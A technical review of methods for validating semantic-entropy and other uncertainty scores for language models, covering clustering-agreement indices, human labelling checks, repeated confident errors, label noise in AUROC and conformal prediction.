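- **The adjusted Rand index** is (a − e)/(m − e). Here e = (a + b)(a + c)/N is the number of pairs that would be together in both groupings on average if someone shuffled the answers among groups of the same sizes, and m is the average of a + b and a + c. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 under such shuffling.
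- **The Fowlkes–Mallows index** is a/√((a + b)(a + c)). It is the geometric mean of two shares: how many of the program's matched pairs are right, and how many of the person's matched pairs the program found.
- **Normalised mutual information** is 2I/(H(T) + H(G)), where T is the person's grouping, G is the program's, and I = H(T) − H(T|G) measures how much the program's groups reveal about the person's. Some researchers divide by the larger entropy instead of the average.

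Mutual information also has a version that corrects for chance. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) uses it to compare how people and a language model sorted utterances into themes. The formula subtracts the mutual information expected under random assignment from both the observed mutual information and the larger of the two entropies, then divides the first result by the second.

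Correcting for chance can reduce a high score to zero. Suppose 20 answers express ten meanings, with two answers for each. A program that puts every answer in its own group finds none of the ten matches. But 180 of the 190 possible pairs of answers differ in meaning, so its Rand index is 180/190, or 0.947. Its adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance, is 0. Its normalised mutual information is 0.87, which also falls to 0 when corrected for chance. The entropy computed from its groups is too high by ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

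The next table applies the indices to the ten answers about Australia's capital, which a person sorts into groups of 6, 3 and 1.

| Program's grouping | Rand | Adjusted Rand | Fowlkes–Mallows | Normalised mutual information | Entropy error in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra and Sydney merged | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.573 |
| Canberra split in half | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.81 | +0.416 |
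| Three Canberra answers moved to Sydney's group | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0 |
| All answers merged | 0.40 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.898 |
| All answers separate | 0.60 | 0 | Undefined | 0.56 | +1.405 |

The Rand index is 0.60 for three very different mistakes. The Fowlkes–Mallows index is the same for merging Canberra and Sydney as for splitting Canberra, although merging lowers the entropy and splitting raises it. Moving three Canberra answers leaves the entropy correct, but the resulting grouping has the lowest adjusted Rand index in the table apart from the two trivial groupings. None of these indices can therefore be used in place of the error in the score.

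Nor could a cleverer index have every desirable property. Meila proved in *Comparing Clusterings: An Axiomatic View* (2005) that no sensible measure of the distance between groupings combines these three:

- **Alignment with refinement:** distances add up along a series of splits, and the distance between two groupings equals the distance from each to their common refinement, added together.
- **Convex additivity:** if two groupings differ only inside the groups of a coarser one, the distance is the average of the distances inside those groups, weighted by their share of the answers.
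- **Boundedness:** the distance has a fixed maximum, however many answers there are.

The conflict appears when a program repeatedly halves a single group of eight answers until each answer stands alone, which takes three rounds. Assume that the distance between a whole sample and its two halves is the same whatever the sample's size. By convex additivity, each round then adds the same distance as halving the whole sample once, and by alignment the total distance is the sum over the rounds. Sixteen answers take four rounds and 32 take five, so the total distance has no upper limit.

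The variation of information has the first two properties but is not bounded, because its maximum, ln n, grows with the sample size. The share of pairs on which two groupings disagree, which is one minus the Rand index, is aligned and bounded but not convexly additive. In a sample with groups of eight and two, halving the larger group separates 16 pairs of answers and halving the smaller separates one, even though the larger group has only four times as many answers. Pair-counting indices therefore give little weight to rare meanings, which can strongly affect the entropy.

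### When all the answers share one meaning

Several indices fail when a person puts all the answers in one group, which is the case that matters most for trusting a model. With ten answers, if the program also puts them all in one group, the adjusted Rand index and normalised mutual information are both 0/0, which software usually reports as 1. If the program splits off a single answer, both indices are 0, the same value as if it had put each answer in its own group. The entropy error, by contrast, is 0.325 nats for the single split and 2.303 nats for ten groups.

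At the opposite extreme, where a person finds ten different meanings, any false merge again makes the adjusted Rand index 0. An average over questions then depends on how many of these extreme cases the sample contains and on how the software handles 0/0. It is clearer to report separately the share of one-meaning questions for which the program found exactly one group and the average entropy error for the rest.

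*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* lists separate results for questions on which a human annotator found one meaning, but some of them look wrong. For example, when DBSCAN's radius grows from 0.05 to 0.15, the reported normalised mutual information falls from 0.65 to 0.25. If each answer outside the dense regions counts as its own group, a wider radius can only join more pairs of answers, which can only improve agreement with the annotator when a question has one meaning. Perhaps the program treated all the answers outside the dense regions as a single group, or the columns cover different questions than their label suggests. The results for questions with several meanings are easier to interpret.

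### Checks on short answers

In the original check, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand from each of two question sets. Their entailment classifier was right on 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples and 95.3% of the samples from CoQA, a set of conversational questions. (Their main text gives 95.5% for CoQA, but no whole number out of 300 gives that figure, while 286 gives 95.3%.) With 300 labels, the margin of error is about three percentage points. They did not report misses and false matches separately, so readers cannot work out how these errors would affect the entropy.

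The accuracy also depended on the sampling settings. Kuhn and colleagues inspected 100 verdicts on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5 and found only 61% correct. Many of these answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage that came with the question, and it is hard to say when two such answers mean the same thing. A check at one temperature therefore doesn't show that the judge is accurate at another.

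Farquhar and colleagues also checked pairs when they compared GPT-3.5 with human raters. The comparison supports their choice of judge, but the groups need to be checked separately because the grouping rule can amplify or absorb the judge's errors.

McCabe and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of complete groupings. GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 answers to each of the 131 POTATO questions, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. These are the average results for questions with more than one meaning:

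| Method | Fowlkes–Mallows | Normalised mutual information | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Two-way entailment, classifier | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Hierarchical DBSCAN | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

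A different method scores best on each index: DBSCAN with a radius of 0.075, entailment judged by GPT-4o-mini, and entailment judged by the classifier. The leading methods' scores are so close that 131 questions are probably too few to tell which method is best. McCabe and colleagues used the classifier for their other experiments because it performed about as well as GPT-4o-mini and cost less.

The effect of the radius is much clearer. Increasing it from 0.05 to 0.15 lowers normalised mutual information from 0.71 to 0.27, but the Fowlkes–Mallows index only from 0.86 to 0.79. This would be expected if the wider radius merges most answers into one large group. For example, if a person sorts ten answers into groups of 9 and 1 and the program merges all ten, the Fowlkes–Mallows index is still 0.89, although normalised mutual information is 0. Someone who looked only at the Fowlkes–Mallows index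 might accept a radius that removes most of the information about meaning.

Only one person sorted the answers, so these results cannot show how much of the disagreement is machine error. A second careful reader's agreement with the first might also have been only 0.85 on some of these indices.

Eikema and colleagues checked their grouping against manual groupings on ten questions. They pool 40 answers per question, 20 from each of two prompts or models, and compare each new answer with a randomly chosen member of each group. The Rand index averaged 0.960, and the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance, averaged 0.476. Mutual information fell from 0.924 to 0.568 after correction for chance. They describe the agreement as high and take it as support for their procedure.

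The adjusted values suggest a less favourable reading. Forty answers make 780 pairs. If the person and the program each match 30 pairs but have only 15 in common, the Rand index is 0.962 and the adjusted index is 0.480, almost exactly the reported averages. In that case the program would miss half of the true matches, and half of the matches it made would be wrong. Other combinations could give similar averages, and ten questions is a very small sample. The adjusted index had a standard deviation of 0.196 between questions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.62 for the mean, still far below 1 even at the upper end.

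Manchingal and colleagues used reference answers to look for false merges. They flagged a question if one of the program's groups contained both an answer that matched the reference and one that did not. With their panel of five fine-tuned models as the judge, they flagged 38% of 500 CoQA questions. They then read 40 of the flagged cases, chosen at random. In 31, the grouping was fine and the string match was wrong, for example because the reference was "5" and an answer said "Five". Seven were real merges of answers at different levels of detail, such as "a friend of his" with "a man named Stephens". Two were too long to classify.

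If those 40 cases are typical, about 7% of all the questions actually had a false merge of this kind, far fewer than the 38% that the automatic test flagged. The method is an easy way to find suspicious groups, but it cannot detect a merger of two different wrong answers, and it does not look for false splits. Manchingal and colleagues also show that the choice of threshold can strongly affect the grouping. For the same answers, grouping with an embedding model gave 1.46 meanings per question at a cosine threshold of 0.5 and 3.22 at 0.8.

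### Longer answers and specialist fields

There is less evidence for answers that are harder to judge. *Calibrated?* used GPT-5-mini to group answers to medical questions. Its researchers read 50 randomly chosen groups to confirm that the answers in each were similar, and left a larger evaluation by experts to future work. Reading groups one at a time can reveal false merges but not false splits, because the reader can't tell whether the same meaning also occurs in another group. For example, if every answer were placed in its own group, this check would find no errors, even if many of the answers meant the same thing.

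*What and Whose Knowledge?* looked for both kinds of error in groups of claims taken from language models' output. Two annotators rated 100 groups from 1 to 5 for cohesion, the extent to which the texts shared at least one piece of information. For 360 cases, they also judged whether a group lacked a claim that belonged in it. Their cohesion ratings correlated at only 0.44, so they discussed the differences and settled them with a third annotator. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a claim was missing.

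The 87% agreement should also be corrected for chance. If both annotators said "nothing missing" in 90% of cases, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, would then be (0.87 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.28. The real value depends on how often each annotator found something missing.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* then used a language model to rate 15,000 further samples. The model's cohesion ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the human labels settled by discussion, higher than the 0.44 between the two annotators. This does not show that the model is more reliable than a person, because discussion removes some of the noise from the labels. The researchers also developed the model's prompts to match these labels, so agreement on new labels might be lower.

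*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) collected entailment labels from three annotators and used the majority label as ground truth. It then chose the entailment classifier with the highest accuracy on MacGyver, a set of practical problems that call for unusual solutions. Testing a classifier on the kind of text it will group is good practice. However, as with a panel of judges, majority labels on separate pairs may not be consistent with any grouping. Asking annotators to sort the whole set of answers into groups avoids this problem.

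These three studies tested the judging of long or specialised answers, but none reports how closely complete groups match the groups qualified experts would make. This gap is serious for medical uses, where putting answers with different meanings in one group could hide a disagreement about treatment.

### The 94% figure

Matta and colleagues write that audits found language models to be about 94% accurate at grouping answers to short factual questions, and that the main errors were wordy refusals wrongly split into separate groups. They use this figure to defend their own grouping, but have no labels of their own. They do not report how many answers the audits covered or what counted as correct.

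Their source is *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether a model's confidence in a meaning matches how often that meaning is right, and forms groups with an entailment classifier. Matta and colleagues instead prompt a language model, Qwen3-30B, to read one reply at a time and either choose an existing label or write a new one. An accuracy measured for the classifier would not apply to this procedure, so the 94% should not count as validation of it.

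Even if the 94% figure were sound, most questions could still have at least one answer in the wrong group. Matta and colleagues sample 16 answers per question. If 94% were the share of answers in the right group and errors were independent, all 16 would be in the right group for only 37% of questions. Errors probably concentrate on certain questions, in which case more questions would be fully correct but the rest would have more misplaced answers each.

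### A validation procedure

A more useful check would take a few days of labelling. It combines the better parts of these studies and avoids their main weaknesses.

1. **Write the labelling rule.** Decide how much detail counts before anyone sees a score, try the rule on a few questions and fix it. Use questions, answer lengths, languages and sampling settings from the intended application.
2. **Sample questions across entropy levels.** Run the program, divide the questions by score, and draw some from each level, including those that score 0 and those near ln n. A question that scores 0 has one group and can contain only false merges, while one that scores ln n has only single answers and can contain only false splits. A sample from one end would therefore miss one type of error completely.
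3. **Have two people sort the answers.** Each sees the question and all its answers in random order, without the program's groups, and works alone. In a specialist field they should be specialists. Record the adjusted Rand index between them before they discuss anything, because it shows how well the program could be expected to do. A third person then settles the differences.
4. **Set the threshold on one part of the questions.** Choose the threshold, judge and grouping rule there, and leave the other part untouched. Divide by question rather than by pair, since pairs from one question share answers and tend to have the same errors. The target should be agreement with the human groups, not the best AUROC.
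5. **Report the errors on the other part.** Give the share of pairs with different meanings that the program merged, the share of pairs with the same meaning that it split, and the average entropy error both with and without its sign. The signed average shows bias. The unsigned average shows the typical size of an error, which positive and negative errors could otherwise hide.

Overall rates have to weight each score level by its share of all questions, because the labelled sample has different shares. Suppose 60% of all questions score 0, 25% score low and 15% score high, and the program makes a false merge in 6%, 10% and 20% of the labelled questions at these levels. With equal numbers labelled from each level, the plain average is 12%. The rate for all questions is 0.6 × 6% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.15 × 20%, or 9.1%.

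Sample size limits what such a check can establish. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen questions contain a false merge, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 17%. If none do, it could still be as high as about 3%. Results for subgroups, such as long answers, are even less certain, so a team that cares about long answers should sample more of them from the start. The team should also repeat the check when it changes the answering model or the temperature.

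## Checking the uncertainty score against correct answers

Even if a program groups answers perfectly, so that two answers share a group exactly when they mean the same thing, the uncertainty score may still fail to predict whether the model is right. How well it predicts this depends on how often the model's answers agree when they are wrong, and measuring that requires correct answers from an outside source.

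### Identical answers, different truths

A model asked ten times for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" every time. Asked ten times for the capital of Turkey, it answers "Istanbul" every time, although the capital is Ankara. The entropy is 0 in both cases. Any score that depends only on the sizes of the groups is the same for both questions, and so is a graded score if the ten answers are equally similar in both cases.

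A program given Turkey's capital could tell the cases apart, but it would be using information from outside the answers. Reading the wording more closely does not help in general. If a model names the same head of government the day before and the day after a change of government, the two sets of answers are identical word for word, so every score computed from them is the same too.

This argument shows that no such score can be right about every question, but the scores can still be useful because agreement can correlate with correctness across many questions. Suppose a model's answers all agree on 700 of 1,000 questions, and it is right on 90% of those but on 40% of the other 300. Its answers then disagree on 72% of the questions it gets wrong and 16% of those it gets right. A score that records only whether the answers agree has an AUROC of 0.78. Among the 700 questions where the answers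 agree, this score cannot separate the 70 wrong answers from the 630 right ones.

These ties limit the AUROC. If a share w of the wrong answers and a share r of the right answers score 0, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − w + wr/2,

because a wrong answer that scores 0 can at best tie with a right one. In the example, the limit is 0.84. For the financial summaries in *From Tokens to Semantics*, where 99% of the hallucinated responses scored 0, the limit depends on r but is never higher than about 0.5. The AUROC of semantic entropy on that dataset was 0.49 for GPT-5.4.

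### The claim that uncertainty scores are clustering

Chen, Da, Liu and Wei draw a broader conclusion in *Position*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that the mainstream methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty are unsupervised clustering, meaning clustering done without correct answers. They discuss three kinds of method:

- **Semantic entropy** forms groups explicitly.
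- **Graph-based scores**, such as the Laplacian eigenvalue score, use the same eigenvalues as spectral clustering.
- **Self-rated truth**, usually called P(true), comes from asking the model whether its own answer is true and reading off the probability of the word "True". Chen and his co-authors projected the hidden states (internal vectors) of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct onto two dimensions. Answers with high and low P(true) fell in separate regions, which they take as evidence of clustering.

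They exclude the entropy of individual tokens, comparisons between separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correctness labels.

The description fits the first two kinds well, but the argument about self-rated truth is weak. Liang and colleagues explain that a language model computes token probabilities by normalising its final hidden state, multiplying it by a matrix and applying a softmax. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of "True" and "False" is therefore a linear function of the normalised state. A flat boundary must separate states with high ratios from states with low ones, however the model produced its verdict. The same separation would appear if every verdict were correct, so the projection cannot be used to tell clustering from fact-checking.

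The argument about identical distributions also doesn't apply when a model rates the truth of its own answers. The model could rate "Canberra" as true and "Istanbul" as false even if it gave each answer in all ten samples for its question.

### Three diagnoses

The first problem *Position* diagnoses is that the scores depend too much on choices such as the number of samples, the equivalence threshold, the temperature and the method itself. To compare methods, *Position* takes the questions that each one rated most uncertain in QASC, a set of science questions. It measures overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both selections divided by the number in at least one. The table converts this to the percentage of one method's selection that the other method also picked. The last row gives approximate values for random selections.

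| Scores compared | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, eigenvalue score | 0.134 (24%) | 0.166 (28%) | 0.266 (42%) |
| Semantic entropy, P(true) | 0.080 (15%) | 0.159 (27%) | 0.229 (37%) |
| Eigenvalue score, P(true) | 0.224 (37%) | 0.319 (48%) | 0.404 (58%) |
| Two random selections | 0.053 (10%) | 0.111 (20%) | 0.176 (30%) |

The overlap is low, and for semantic entropy and P(true) it is not far above chance. But the figures come from one model and one question set, and ties may have lowered them. With ten samples, entropy computed from counts can take at most 42 values, so a cut at 10% may split a large group of tied questions arbitrarily.

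The table also gives little support to the claim that all three scores work the same way. Semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score both measure how answers spread over groups, yet the eigenvalue score overlaps more with P(true) than with semantic entropy.

The second diagnosis is that researchers reward agreement among samples and assume that the model's most common answer is true. This is right about what the scores measure but wrong about how researchers test them, because computing AUROC against correctness labels is already external validation of the score. *Position* makes this point in reply to an objection, but it also says that the field has no external check comparable to the adjusted Rand index, which validates groups rather than scores.

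The third diagnosis is that nobody can observe how uncertain a model is. Researchers therefore use correctness as a substitute, and correctness labels contain errors. Liang and colleagues agree that uncertainty has no ground truth and say that a score must be evaluated against a target that has one. For someone who wants to catch wrong answers, though, correctness is the real target.

### Belief or truth

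*Position* argues that an uncertainty score should be judged by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, because safety depends on telling them apart. One might object that a score should measure what a model believes. If biased training data has led the model to a firm but false belief, a good score should then indicate high confidence, and the fault lies with the model. *Position* replies that such a score is of little use as a safeguard, and that researchers already judge scores by correctness.

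The reply is convincing about what users need, but it includes the concession that a score can measure the model's belief accurately and still fail to warn users about wrong answers. AUROC against correctness is a fair test of how well the score warns users, but a low AUROC does not show that the score measures belief inaccurately.

Semantic entropy needs an additional assumption even as a measure of belief. Matta and colleagues distinguish a model's credence, which is the probability it assigns to an answer being correct and reflects uncertainty about the world, from the probability that it generates that answer through random sampling. The assumption, which they call "sampling faithfulness", is that these two probabilities are equal. It cannot hold at every temperature, because changing the temperature changes how often the model gives each answer without adding any information about the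 world.

They also tested whether agreement among samples behaves like a probability. Answering a two-step question correctly requires getting the second step right, so confidence should be at least as high when the program supplies the first step's answer and asks only for the second. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with 16 samples per question, confidence was lower when the first answer was supplied in 31% of cases. Some of these violations are probably sampling noise. The rest mean that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that its answers do not reflect its beliefs.

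Calibration against correct answers is not enough to validate an uncertainty score. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers given a confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time. Matta and colleagues point out that a program could achieve this by assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy, which would not help identify the wrong answers.

### How often models repeat the same mistake

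In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well several methods detect errors that a model repeats (self-consistent errors) and, separately, errors that vary between samples. They drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all the samples meant the same as the model's most likely answer. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two question sets.

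| Method | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| P(true) | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Classifier on the model's hidden states | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.79 to 0.88 | 0.89 to 0.95 |

The result for semantic entropy is largely built into the test. Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors because all their samples shared one meaning, so their entropy should be about 0. The ceiling formula then limits the AUROC to r/2. The lowest value, 0.36, is what one would expect if 73% of the right answers also scored 0. (Values slightly above 0.5 could arise if the program computed the entropy from different samples.)

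In the other rows of the table, P(true) does better than chance on repeated errors, which is further evidence that it measures something besides agreement. The classifiers do better still, but they learn from answers labelled right or wrong. Each was trained on one question set and tested on the other.

Adding a second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of them.

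Tan and colleagues also counted errors for nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so repeated errors make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. The models date from 2024, but the problem persists, since the zero scores in *From Tokens to Semantics* come from tests that included GPT-5.4.

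A model may also be confidently wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, such as a child requesting help with a school project, and kept the wrong answers. On three measures of certainty, including semantic entropy, between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers scored above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

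These percentages do not apply to errors in general. Simhi and colleagues chose prompts that had induced errors in early trials, left out questions to which the model did not know the answer, and used models with at most 27 billion parameters. Some errors will also exceed any certainty threshold unless certainty perfectly separates correct answers from wrong ones. But the confident errors overlapped across prompts more than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors under two different prompts had a Jaccard similarity of 17% when semantic entropy measured certainty, compared with 3% for random subsets of the errors. Since the model can answer these questions correctly, sampling under several prompts might expose some of the errors by producing answers that disagree.

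In long answers, samples can also agree because each sentence depends on what came before. If a biography has already given the wrong birth year, samples of the next sentence may all build on that error. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy for false claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for those that started a run of false claims. There were 10,900 follow-on claims and only 2,858 first ones.

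This comparison shows that a threshold set to catch the first false claim would miss more of the false claims that follow. It does not give a detection rate, because it includes no true claims. If true claims also score lower later in an answer, the detector might rank claims just as well there.

Token probabilities can help detect hallucinations when semantic entropy is 0, meaning that all the sampled answers fall into one group. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, a score called TopK combines the entropy of the most likely next tokens with how much the model's confidence varies between samples. On such questions, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinated responses than for other responses on six of seven datasets. However, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated responses, depending on the dataset, scored below the median for other responses. An uninformative score would put 50% there, so the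 benefit ranges from considerable on some datasets to none on others.

### What theory says about labelled errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector can work out if a language model ever produces a false statement. They assume a possibly infinite list of worlds, each of which determines which statements are true. An opponent picks the actual world and shows the detector that world's true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but must eventually show every one. The detector can check whether a statement is true in a given world and whether the model can produce it. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on.

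Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from the same examples. Gold and Angluin had already shown that identifying the actual world this way is impossible for many collections of worlds.

A simple example shows why. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n only the first n statements are true, and in one further world they all are. The language model can produce every statement. The opponent shows statement 1 repeatedly until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates, which it must do eventually, because this could be world 1. The opponent then does the same with statement 2, statement 3 and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so the actual world is the one in which all are true and the model never hallucinates. But the detector has guessed infinitely many times that the model hallucinates,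 so it never settles on the right answer.

(Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the true statements in world i are the multiples of i, and say that no detector exists for it. That appears to be a mistake. The smallest number shown eventually equals i, so a learner can identify the world, and by their own theorem a detector exists.)

If the opponent must instead show every statement, labelled true or false, a detector always exists. It can classify the model as not hallucinating until it receives a statement that is labelled false and that the model can produce. Any such statement will eventually appear. This strategy requires no learning, so we can't infer from the theorem how many labels a practical detector needs or how well it would judge statements without labels.

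Karbasi and colleagues assume that every statement is clearly true or false, that the examples contain no mistakes, that there are no prompts, and that the detector has unlimited time and computing power. They argue that most of these simplifications make detection easier, which strengthens the negative result. But their standard of success is much stricter than users need. The detector has to determine with certainty whether the language model ever produces a false statement, whereas an uncertainty score only has to rank wrong answers above right ones more often than not. The theorem therefore does not conflict with an AUROC of 0.78 or even 0.95.

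### How wrong labels change the ranking of methods

Evaluating an uncertainty score against correctness requires labeling the answers as correct or incorrect. Many studies do this by counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and others ask a language model. Both methods mislabel some answers, and how much this distorts the evaluation depends on whether the errors are related to the uncertainty score.

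Random mistakes make all methods look worse. If each label is flipped with probability p, then according to Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*,

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

If right and wrong answers are equally common, flipping 10% of the labels lowers a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74. If 90% of the answers are right, the same error rate lowers it to about 0.65, because half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right. In both cases, every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking of the methods changes only by chance.

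Systematic labelling errors can change how uncertainty scores rank against each other. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) proves that the measured AUROC is biased when labelling errors are correlated with the uncertainty score. Its main example is answer length, since some word-overlap measures penalise long answers and some uncertainty scores rise with length.

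Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, and 80% of each are right. The labels are correct except that they mark half of the right long answers as wrong. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so its true AUROC as an uncertainty score is 0.5, but its AUROC measured with these labels is 0.71. A useful score that is unrelated to length and has a true AUROC of 0.75 drops to 0.63 with the same labels, so it ranks below length.

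Santilli and colleagues observed this effect when they tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling correctness, on four models and four datasets. Answer length was competitive with serious methods when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but it ranked last when a language model judged the answers. The language-model judges also agreed most closely with human labels on 450 answers.

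Semantic entropy can have a version of the same problem. If an entailment judge fails to match long answers with short ones that mean the same thing, it splits groups and raises the entropy. If a similar judge labels correctness, it may also mark a long right answer as wrong because the reference is short. The two errors would then coincide and raise the AUROC, although neither judgement had improved. Using different kinds of judge for grouping and labelling is therefore safer.

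Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing the labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the labelling that most favoured each of 14 methods. Semantic entropy was among the top three in 12.5% of settings under their reference labels and in 33% under the labels that favoured it most. For perplexity, a simple measure based on token probabilities, the share rose from 12.5% to 44%.

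Computing the AUROC separately with several judges and prompts and then averaging the results reduces its variation. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many of the differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten brought little further benefit. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

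### Remedies and their limits

Tasks with checkable answers avoid most of the labelling problem. *Position* proposes that every uncertainty method should first pass tests on mathematics with fixed answers or code that a program can run. Ielanskyi and colleagues ran similar tests on Python problems checked by unit tests and on writing tasks whose constraints a program can verify. Different methods did well on different tasks, and simple methods were often competitive.

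This is a good minimum requirement, but success on such tasks may not carry over to ordinary questions. Judging whether two programs do the same thing is different from judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, so results on code provide little evidence about how well an entailment judge works. Unit tests can also miss bugs.

**The detection rate at a low false-alarm rate** is the share of wrong answers that a system flags when it may flag only a small share of right ones. It shows failures that AUROC does not. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the AUROC was 0.78. If the system may flag only 1% of right answers, it can flag just one in sixteen of the questions with disagreement, and it catches 4.5% of the errors. To catch any of the 70 errors on questions with full agreement, it would have to flag answers from a group in which 90% are right.

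*Position* recommends allowing false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. Measuring performance at that limit takes many thousands of labelled answers, since even one false alarm in 1,000 right answers would break it. *From Tokens to Semantics* uses more practical limits of 1% to 15%, but its datasets have at most 200 questions, so a 1% limit allows at most two false alarms. On the datasets where detection worked reasonably well, methods that used token probabilities or labelled training data mostly did best at the paper's strictest limits.

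**Reporting results across parameter settings** makes it harder to show only the most favourable result. *Position* suggests plotting AUROC against a setting such as temperature and measuring the area under that curve. The curve itself would be more useful, because the area depends on the range chosen. Near temperature 0, all samples are the same, so every method that relies on disagreement has an AUROC of about 0.5. Including that region lowers the area without revealing much.

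Unlike the equivalence threshold, which affects only how the program measures a fixed set of answers, the temperature changes the answers themselves, so some sensitivity to it is expected. *From Tokens to Semantics* shows that this sensitivity can be large for classifiers that combine semantic and token-based information. As the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.2, their average AUROC fell from 0.700 to 0.461 on ambiguous questions but rose from 0.634 to 0.706 on questions that require combining several facts, and no single temperature was best for both.

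**Conformal prediction** returns a set of answers instead of a score, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. A simple version works as follows for a target of 1 − α, such as 90%:

1. Collect n questions with known answers and sample the model's answers to each.
2. For each question, compute how poorly the right answer fits the samples, for example as one minus the share of samples that give it.
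3. Sort these n values and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new question, return every possible answer whose value is no higher than the cut-off.

The set then contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α if the new question and the n earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Questions drawn independently from one pool are exchangeable. The guarantee holds because the value for the new question's right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values.

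The probability is an average over new questions and over possible collections of earlier ones. It does not apply to each question or topic separately, or to the questions for which the set contains a single answer. It also does not hold if the earlier questions come from trivia quizzes and the new ones are medical.

*Position* argues that conformal prediction exposes confident errors because the prediction set must grow until it includes the right answer. Conformal prediction's guarantee does not imply that a confident error shows up as an unusually large set, although that claim appears in a summary of *Position* on its lead author's website.

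Suppose n is 99 and the target is 90%, so the cut-off is the 90th value. On seven questions the model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, and on the other 92 the right answer appears at least twice. The right answer's value is 1 for the seven questions and at most 0.8 for the rest, so the cut-off is at most 0.8. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times on a new question, the set contains only that answer. The guarantee still holds because the set may miss the right answer up to 10% of the time, and all of those misses can be confident errors.

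If there are 12 such questions instead of seven, the 90th value is 1, and every set includes every possible answer, even for questions the model always gets right. Large sets show that the score fails too often overall, but not which questions it fails on. Average set size at equal coverage is therefore a reasonable way to compare uncertainty methods, but a small set does not guarantee that a particular answer is right.

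The procedure also needs a judge to decide which samples match the known answer. If the judge puts a right and a wrong answer in the same group, the program may count the group as correct while showing the user the wrong answer.
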